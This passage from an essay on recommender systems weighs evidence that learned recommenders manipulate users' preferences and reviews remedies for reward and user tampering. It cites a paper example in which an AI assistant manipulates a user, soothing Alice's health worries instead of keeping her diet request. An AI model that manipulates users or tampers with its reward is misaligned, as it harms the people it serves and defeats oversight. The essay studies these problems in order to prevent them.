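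I think Shah was right about the evidence available at the time. We now have better data on whether feeds change people, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a recommender has learned to exploit that effect.

### Finding a small effect in a large log

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues at Google (2019) describe the learner's difficulties in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. They see the main promises of reinforcement learning for recommenders as identifying a user's hidden state and influencing it, for example by creating new interests. But some of these changes take months, as Google's studies of ads had found, and a policy's influence can play out over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. The long-run effect of any single recommendation is often tiny compared with the differences in immediate reward.

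Small effects take a lot of data to detect. If two posts differ by 0.2 in their chance of an immediate click, about 100 showings of each are enough to detect the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold. Now suppose that showing one of them adds 0.05 clicks in total over the next 1,000 posts. The learner has to detect that difference in a total that varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16 clicks, which takes about 1.6 million showings of each post, all to users in comparable states.

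Mladenov and colleagues illustrate the problem with two kinds of item. "Chocolate" gets more engagement now but slowly lowers the user's satisfaction, which reduces all later engagement. "Kale" gets less engagement now but raises satisfaction. The best policy gives kale to dissatisfied users and chocolate to satisfied ones, but the long-run values of the two items are close at every level of satisfaction. When the researchers added noise to the satisfaction level the learner observed, ten runs of tabular Q-learning produced values that were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels, and the resulting policies were very poor. The best policy would have left users more satisfied, so the same noise also hinders influence that people would welcome.

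The logs may also contain few of the long, consistent sequences that steering requires, because older recommenders chose most of the posts in them, with little random exploration. In the gardening example, only about 1.3% of sessions contained enough outrage for steering to be worthwhile.

Users also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, mention friends, family and other sources of information as limits on a recommender's influence. These outside influences can also lead a learning system to credit its recommendations for changes they didn't cause. For example, if an election makes people more interested in politics for a month, the system may credit the political posts it showed early in the month for a later rise in clicks that the election caused.

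The recommender's record of the user may not show a change of mind. A table of clicks per category can't distinguish someone who has lost interest in politics from someone who has had a busy week at work. Accuracy may also matter, since in Krueger and colleagues' simulation the extra drift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate.

Large platforms' greatest advantage is volume. If 100 million people each see 100 posts a day, the platform logs ten billion showings daily. Even if only one in 10,000 shows the right kind of post to the right kind of user, 1.6 million examples accumulate in under two days, although the later clicks take longer to arrive. Small gains are also worth pursuing at that scale. Kuaishou, for example, appears to consider a 0.02% rise in retention worthwhile.

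The learner also doesn't need a separate plan for each person. If slightly favouring one type of post raises the average user's later engagement, data from every user can help the learner discover this. Such crude steering should be much easier to learn than the three-stage strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

Some of the other obstacles are shrinking. Many newer ranking models process a user's past actions in order, whereas older ones relied on running totals. A model that has both the posts it showed and the user's responses can distinguish someone on their fourth outrage post from someone on their first, as the gardening example required.

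Mladenov and colleagues also found that making the learner repeat the same kind of recommendation for a while partly remedies the problem of slow, noisy effects. If the effects in the example above add up, a run of 100 steering posts yields 5 extra clicks over the next 1,000 posts, compared with 0.05 for a single steering post. About 160 such runs would be enough to detect the gain. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* cites this method as a reason to think the long-horizon problem "seems addressable". An A/B test has the same benefit because each arm repeats its policy for weeks.

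These calculations suggest that learning to steer users looks difficult for a recommender that attributes results to single posts, but feasible for one that compares whole styles of feed. They can't show whether any company's recommender has learned to do it.

### Two audits of what platforms show

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommender from the effect of users' tastes. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person they ran four logged-in bots, which all watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same record of all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. Of the other three, one followed the top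 sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real people's, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The gap neither grew nor shrank as the bots watched more. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Within about 30 videos of the switch, far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar, though they lingered on the homepage.

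This is evidence against amplification, at least on YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change. It can't be evidence about whether recommendations change users, because a bot has no opinions. The comparison also treats the real person's viewing as their own taste, though years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped that taste. An auditor who looks only at content could even mistake steering for moderation. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarized left-wing users by showing them right-wing posts, so an auditor who measured only the balance of the feed at that stage would have seen it become more diverse.

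Twitter's ranking amplified divisive content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them.

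Milli and colleagues measured users' feelings immediately after each tweet. They found amplification and a momentary reaction, but didn't test whether users changed for longer. Twitter's algorithm at about that time predicted ten kinds of engagement with a single tweet, which favours reallyeli's simpler explanation over Russell's.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The best evidence of lasting influence comes from a field experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 of them completed a survey afterwards, so the measure of their opinions didn't depend on what they clicked.

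Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime. Their partisanship and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on the opinions of people already using it.

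Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was turned off. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently. If the explanation is right, it matters for whether a recommender could learn to steer users, as well as for whether it can influence them, because the recommender can observe changes in which accounts they follow.

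This experiment shows that the algorithmic feed changed users' opinions, but not that X gained from the change. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so people would probably have engaged more with it even if their opinions had stayed the same. The experiment can't separate the effect of more popular posts on engagement from any effect of the change in opinions.

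Researchers can also change people's attitudes by reordering a feed themselves. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

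In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and broader test. A browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, such as a feed with more constructive posts and fewer toxic ones. After up to six months, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one had narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. An index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

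Six months of reordering did not have a larger effect than ten days, though the interventions differ. Stray and colleagues think they measured something close to the final effect, because users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. A reward that depends on small effects adding up over years would require those effects to keep growing, and nothing here suggests that they do. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

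In the same experiment, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, as one would expect if their recommenders were already good at holding attention. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. If a few researchers could increase people's time on X without trying to, its recommender had not found every easy gain, and I would be surprised if it had found the much harder gains from steering users. X may have been optimizing something other than time, though.

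Shorter experiments have found smaller effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people slanted recommendations on a video site that imitated YouTube and found limited effects on polarization. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result supports Freitas-Groff's point that a single sitting changes people little, but it is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

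### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

One experiment does show a system gaining use, though not necessarily because its users changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to use it less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

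Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. In their account, some users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had shown them too few to learn this. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more of that content by itself.

Luo and colleagues inferred preferences from behaviour on the platform, so their experiment can't rule out that a week of celebrity videos created some of the taste. The recommender would have made the same update whether or not it did, and a myopic recommender could have made that update too. But the case shows how a learner could overcome the lack of exploration in its logs. Platforms regularly boost influencers, sponsored videos and political messages for reasons of their own, and each boost generates data that the recommender's usual choices would not.

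### The experiment that would settle the matter

Freitas-Groff suggested exposing one group to a recommender and another group to none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. Reallyeli objected that this would not show why the algorithm had that effect. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani propose three linked experiments on a single platform to test how engagement affects what people see, how what they see affects what they think, and how what they think affects their engagement. Positive results on all three would establish a feedback loop. But a myopic recommender can also drive such a loop, so the experiments would not distinguish steering from a side effect of myopic recommendation.

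The evidence lacks a comparison of recommenders trained on different time horizons. A platform could train two recommenders with the same candidate posts, user records, model and definition of engagement. One would credit a recommendation with only the immediate response, and the other with engagement over, say, the next three months. The platform would randomly assign each user to one of them for at least six months.

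Each recommender would have to learn only from its own users. Otherwise, the long-horizon one would evaluate its early recommendations partly by the results of another system's later ones. Both would show a small share of random posts, to give them an equal chance of finding a strategy for steering users. The company would also have to avoid tuning the myopic recommender for retention during the test, because that would partly reward it for the long-term effects it is supposed to ignore.

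An independent survey firm would ask both groups about their opinions and interests before, during and after the test, including people who had left the platform. At the end, everyone would get the same feed for a few weeks to reveal any lasting change in clicking. Hohnhold and colleagues used this check in their ads studies and call it a post-period.

| Long-horizon group compared with the myopic group | Most likely explanation |
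|---|---|
| More engagement during the test, but the same survey answers and the same clicking in the post-period | better matching or timing |
| Different survey answers, but the same clicking in the post-period | the longer horizon changed people without a lasting gain |
| Different survey answers and more clicking in the post-period | the longer horizon changed people in a way that pays |
| No difference on any measure | no strategy worth finding, or the learner missed it |

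The third result would be strong evidence for influence and payoff, but the change in users might still be a by-product of something else the long-horizon recommender had learned. Reallyeli's proposed test would help by giving the algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click and one they are less likely to click but that polarizes those who do. The random posts would help researchers find such items by showing which ones lead to more clicking later. If the long-horizon recommender chose these items at the expense of immediate clicks and the myopic one didn't, it would have learned to steer.

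The experiment would need to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in people's attitudes, about the size that Stray and colleagues found, would take roughly 18,000 completed surveys in each group. Their last survey had only 22% as many respondents as their first, and with similar losses each group would have to start with about 80,000 people. These numbers are far beyond most academic budgets but small for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and adjusting for earlier answers would reduce them.

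Companies already keep groups of users apart for long periods. For example, Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, which covers nine years, used a group of users from whom Facebook had withheld ads. Outsiders could try a smaller version with a browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues built. But a learner trained this way would have data from only a few thousand people, so if it failed to find a steering strategy, that would be weak evidence that a learner with data from a billion people would also fail.

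## Ways to remove the incentive or limit its effects

Researchers had designed remedies for reward-function tampering, in which an agent alters the rule that scores it, before Kasirzadeh and Evans defined user tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that most of these remedies would not stop a recommender from steering its users, because they depend on a condition that a recommender breaks as soon as it learns from clicks.

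### Remedies for reward-function tampering

Everitt and Hutter compared four designs on their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it to reward diamonds. Each design changes what the agent maximizes. The guarantees for three of them hold only under "uninformativity", the assumption that knowing the reward function does not help predict how the world will respond to the agent's next action.

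| What the agent maximizes | What it does on the grid | Needs uninformativity? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's reward function, allowing for the chance that a later one will guide its later actions | avoids the user and collects rocks | yes |
| Today's reward function, planning as if it would never change | doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds | no |
| The reward the user intends, which it infers from the user's feedback | goes to the user first, then collects diamonds | yes |
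| The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | predicts the correction and collects diamonds | yes |

The grid satisfies the uninformativity condition because a push moves a rock the same way whether the rock's reward is 1 or −1. In a recommender, the user state θ takes the place of the reward function's settings, and knowing θ helps with prediction. For example, someone who knows that Alice likes politics can predict her next click better than someone who has only her record. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the condition could hold only if the record contained no measure of how well earlier recommendations had done. Without that measure, a reinforcement learner couldn't connect its recommendations with their results, so it couldn't learn.

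They think the design that ignores future changes might transfer to recommender systems, since it doesn't need uninformativity. But Everitt and Hutter's guarantee for it still requires that the reward function have no direct effect on what happens next. A user doesn't meet this condition, because the user's clicks directly affect what happens next, so the remedy can work only if the reward comes from a stored model of the user, which does meet it.

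### Rewarding clicks that a frozen model predicts

*Agent Incentives* proposes a recommender of this kind. The company first trains a separate model of the user's preferences, then rewards the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts. Recommendations can still change the user but not the model, so steering the user doesn't increase the reward. In the gardening and outrage example, a model of the user's starting tastes gives every outrage item a value of 0.3, however many the user has seen. The reward is 3.0 for ten outrage items and 5.0 for ten gardening items, so the recommender shows gardening, although outrage would have brought 6.9 real clicks.

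The model has to predict what the original user would click. If the company trained it on ordinary logs, some of the data would come from people who had already seen six outrage items and clicked 90% of the next ones. The model would treat part of that acquired taste as original. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually. That removes the effect of posts shown just before, but not the effect of years on the platform.

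Freezing the model also makes it go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. If the model gives political posts a 5% chance of a click and sports posts 30%, the recommender will keep showing sports even after the real chance for politics has risen to 50%. Over ten items, that user would click three times on average instead of five. Updating the model would fix this, but the updated model would also reflect any interest in politics that the feed had created. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the remedy has to wait for a better understanding of how preferences change independently of what people see on the platform.

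The starting preferences may also be the wrong ones to preserve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Bob rates conspiracy content highly once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If a company built its model of him at that point, a recommender would do best by keeping him a conspiracy theorist, and by drawing him back in if he lost interest by chance. The paper calls this "reward lock-in", and adds that periodic retraining might not end it, because Bob would keep asking for the same content.

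A frozen reward also doesn't always prevent preference changes. In an example that the same paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Derek changes his mind because the assistant satisfied his original wish, even though the assistant gains nothing from the change.

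### Leaving out the gain that comes through the user

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one possible example. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gets full credit for everything except what it gains by changing the delicate part.

They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path takes so long that the reward is only 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but opens the short path. An ordinary agent does this and collects the reward of 10.

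Here the delicate part of the world is the person's position. To value each action, the path-specific agent calculates what it would earn if the person were still on the path. The person would then block the short path, so barging earns nothing and the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. A designer could have got the same behaviour with a penalty of 11 for barging, which would bring the ordinary agent's total to −1. A penalty works in this example because everyone agrees that pushing people into rivers is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues developed their method for cases such as users' preferences, where nobody knows what penalty to set.

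The agent still adapts to changes it didn't plan. In a second version, it takes a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes barges by accident. When that puts the person in the river, it takes the short path, and its average reward rises to 1.43. A recommender that worked this way would start from the user's current tastes at each step. It would show politics to someone who had become interested in politics, which a frozen model would not. But like a myopic recommender, it would also cater to a taste for outrage that had arisen by accident.

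The calculation requires the number of clicks that would follow if showing an item had no effect on the user's tastes. Companies can't observe this number, and experiments can't supply it beyond a single step, so the designer has to simulate users. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to model the users' tastes: simulate them under a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how they drift, or hold them fixed.

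They tested all three path-specific versions on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where selection for accuracy had favoured recommenders that changed their users. Each version scored recommenders as if their users' interests had followed the assumed course. Over 100 random seeds, users' interests drifted less under all three versions than under ordinary selection, whereas context swapping ended with more drift. The three versions were about as accurate as ordinary selection and took less than 15% more training time. The default-policy version did slightly better than the other two. The mix of users changed as fast as before, which the researchers intended because they considered it legitimate to win loyal users through good service.

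Some drift remained, since even random recommendations cause some in this simulation. Removing the incentive therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content, given their present view of the world, also happens to be radicalizing. A recommender would radicalize this user even with no incentive to do so. They also note that proving a state stable seems hard, though one bad case is enough to prove it unstable.

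This experiment changed how recommenders were selected, not what each one learned, so companies could try something similar in A/B tests. A company could pick a new group of users each day from those on the old version, as in Google's ads studies, and score new recommenders only on these people. A recommender then couldn't win the test by changing people over several weeks. This method wouldn't need a model of anyone's preferences, but it also wouldn't credit recommenders for slow effects that users welcome, such as coming to like a new channel.

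### Penalizing unusual changes in preferences

Carroll and colleagues leave the incentive in place and add a penalty to counter it. Their method first predicts how a recommender would change users' preferences if it were deployed. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from the history of what the user saw and chose. Because preferences can't be observed, an assumed rule converts them into a predicted choice from the next slate of recommendations, and the network is trained to match users' real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make recommendations to the network, add each simulated choice to the history and repeat.

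They then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes in preferences that the designer trusts not to be a serious problem. They use two safe shifts. One is no change from the user's starting preferences, and the other is the way preferences would move if the user got random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. Every item a user chooses gets three values, based on the user's preferences at the time, the starting preferences, and the natural ones. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of these values, with equal weights, so it loses reward when people choose things they would not have valued without its influence.

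Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 past histories of ten choices each. Users choose more consistently in some regions of preference space, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for engagement drove preferences into one of these regions. A myopic recommender did so to a lesser degree, and random recommendations left preferences more spread out.

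| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the summed score, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalized reinforcement learner. The 35% gap is better evidence than the 40% gap, because the penalized recommender was trying to maximize this score and the other two were not. Of those two, the one that moved people further scored lower.

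Measured by engagement alone, the penalized reinforcement learner did worse than the unpenalized one, getting 30% less. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it. The size of the loss is weak evidence about real platforms, however, because the researchers chose a setting in which steering users would increase engagement.

The table assumes perfect knowledge of how users change. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely on the neural network's simulated users. The penalized reinforcement learner still scored 15.52 with the "real" simulated users, almost as high as before. But the network overestimated the unpenalized one's score, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but a company that used such a forecast to decide whether a recommender was safe enough could seriously underestimate the harm.

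### Which changes are natural

How well the penalty works depends on its reference. A random feed, unlike no feed, exposes people to whatever the catalogue contains. If half the items in the gardening and outrage example are outrage, a random feed will itself increase people's taste for outrage.

| Feed of ten items | Clicks | Clicks by starting tastes | Clicks by tastes after a random feed | Sum |
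|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage only | 6.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Gardening only | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

With equal weights, the penalized recommender would still choose outrage over gardening, by a small margin. If only one item in ten were outrage, the natural value of the outrage feed would fall to 3.5 and its sum to 13.4, and the recommender would show gardening. Whether it shows the same feed to the same user therefore depends on what else people have uploaded.

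Carroll and colleagues describe the random feed as approximating an ideal they can't measure, in which people can access and process all content directly, without a recommender selecting it. They also accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will affect some harmless recommenders. The guitar lessons would do badly under this penalty, for example, because judged by the user's starting tastes, ten lessons are worth 3.0 clicks and ten concert clips are worth 5.0, even if the user comes to love playing.

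*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines eight objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences change, and finds a flaw in each. One objective judges a system by users' natural preferences, meaning those they would have developed without it. This gives up on helping people change for the better, and it can still produce unwanted influence, as with Derek's poetry. A stricter objective allows only policies that leave preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing satisfies this objective.

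The paper's own proposal permits influence if it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the policy does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the user could come to have. This would rule out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects. It would also rule out the guitar lessons if inaction meant a feed of concert clips, because the user's starting tastes favour the clips. A recommender that followed this rule would be safe but often useless.

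### Shortening the horizon

Shortening the horizon is much simpler, because it leaves the system no time to make up the reward it loses while changing the user. The same paper proves a partial converse for a simplified user with two possible states who can't go back once changed. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, then a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile, however much reward is lost at first.

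But a recommender with a short horizon also ignores the clicks it will lose later. In the astronomy example, where one sensational video puts the user off later ones, a myopic recommender shows the sensational video first and collects 3.4 clicks over ten items. One that plans ten items ahead shows it last and collects 5.2. The paper makes the same point with clickbait, and notes that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

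Shortening the horizon removes the reward for slow persuasion but again rewards tricks that people resent later. This seems reasonable for political content, where a change of opinion might never reduce engagement, but it is a poor choice for clickbait, which drives people away. A company would also have to check that its retraining and A/B tests weren't lengthening the horizon again.

### Planning ahead only for other stakeholders

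Kasirzadeh and Evans propose using reinforcement learning only in the models that represent creators, society and other groups. This would keep some of the benefits of planning. User engagement would remain the main influence on what people see.

Whether this would prevent tampering depends on what the other models maximize. Every click on a video is also a click for its creator, so a model that planned ahead to maximize creators' total clicks would be adding up the same numbers as one that planned ahead for user engagement. In the gardening example, the creators would get 6.9 clicks from the outrage feed and 5.0 from the gardening feed, so their model would favour steering the user. Kuaishou's system counts a viewer's later follows and gifts to a creator, which can serve as a measure of both user engagement and benefit to creators.

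The proposal could work if the planning models had goals that didn't depend on how users responded. For example, a company might want new creators to get a certain share of places in the feed over a month. That share depends on what the recommender shows, not on who clicks, so changing users' tastes wouldn't help achieve it. Fairness between creators is a better fit for this approach than creators' income, which depends more on users' responses.

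### Rewarding satisfaction

Companies can also change what they count as success, and many have started to. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, and Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Meta. The two had recently published a paper based on a workshop with staff from several large platforms. Stray said that platforms now commonly ask people what they thought of a post, train a model to predict the answer, and use the prediction in ranking. YouTube, for example, asks whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading. Stray thinks the answers help because clicks don't show how someone felt afterwards.

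A recommender that ranks by a predicted answer about one post is still close to myopic. Rewarding the answers that people give a month later would bring back the incentive to steer, but better questions can still remove the incentive for some kinds of steering. In the outrage example, the user ends up clicking 90% of outrage items. If the user is glad of only a third of those clicks but of every click on gardening, the expected reward is 0.3 for an outrage item and 0.5 for a gardening item, so steering no longer increases the reward. If the user comes to be glad of every click on outrage, steering increases the reward as much as before. Rewarding satisfaction therefore helps with compulsive use, which people regret, but not with steering that also changes what people approve of.

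*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives an example of the second kind. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. The paper argues that rating a whole experience afterwards makes the problem worse, because the person's earlier objections no longer count. Bob's first rating of −100 counts against a recommender that adds up his ratings as he gives them, but it disappears if he rates the experience only after he has been converted.

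Surveys are widely used, but in early 2024 they supplemented engagement rather than replacing it. Iyer told Hendrix that engagement terms still dominated ranking, partly because a change that looks bad in this quarter's figures may take two years to prove its worth. Stray also said there was public evidence that Facebook had removed some engagement terms, probably those for comments and reshares, from its ranking of political posts. Two other platforms told the workshop that they were doing the same. This comes close to treating political opinions as delicate. If comments on political posts add nothing to its reward, the recommender gains less from making users more eager to write them, although it may still gain from their visits.

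Users can also resist, at least in theory. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who choose deliberately whether to open something but then watch impulsively for longer than they would like. Users who look far enough ahead can train the algorithm by refusing tempting items, while the rest end up with what serves the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, reduces how far ahead they need to look. Stray described a real example, the small X on Facebook and Instagram posts that removes a post and records that it was unwelcome. People use it much more than other controls, which only 1% or 2% of users ever use. The X can correct a feed that is wrong about what someone likes, but a person whose tastes the feed has already changed has no reason to press it.
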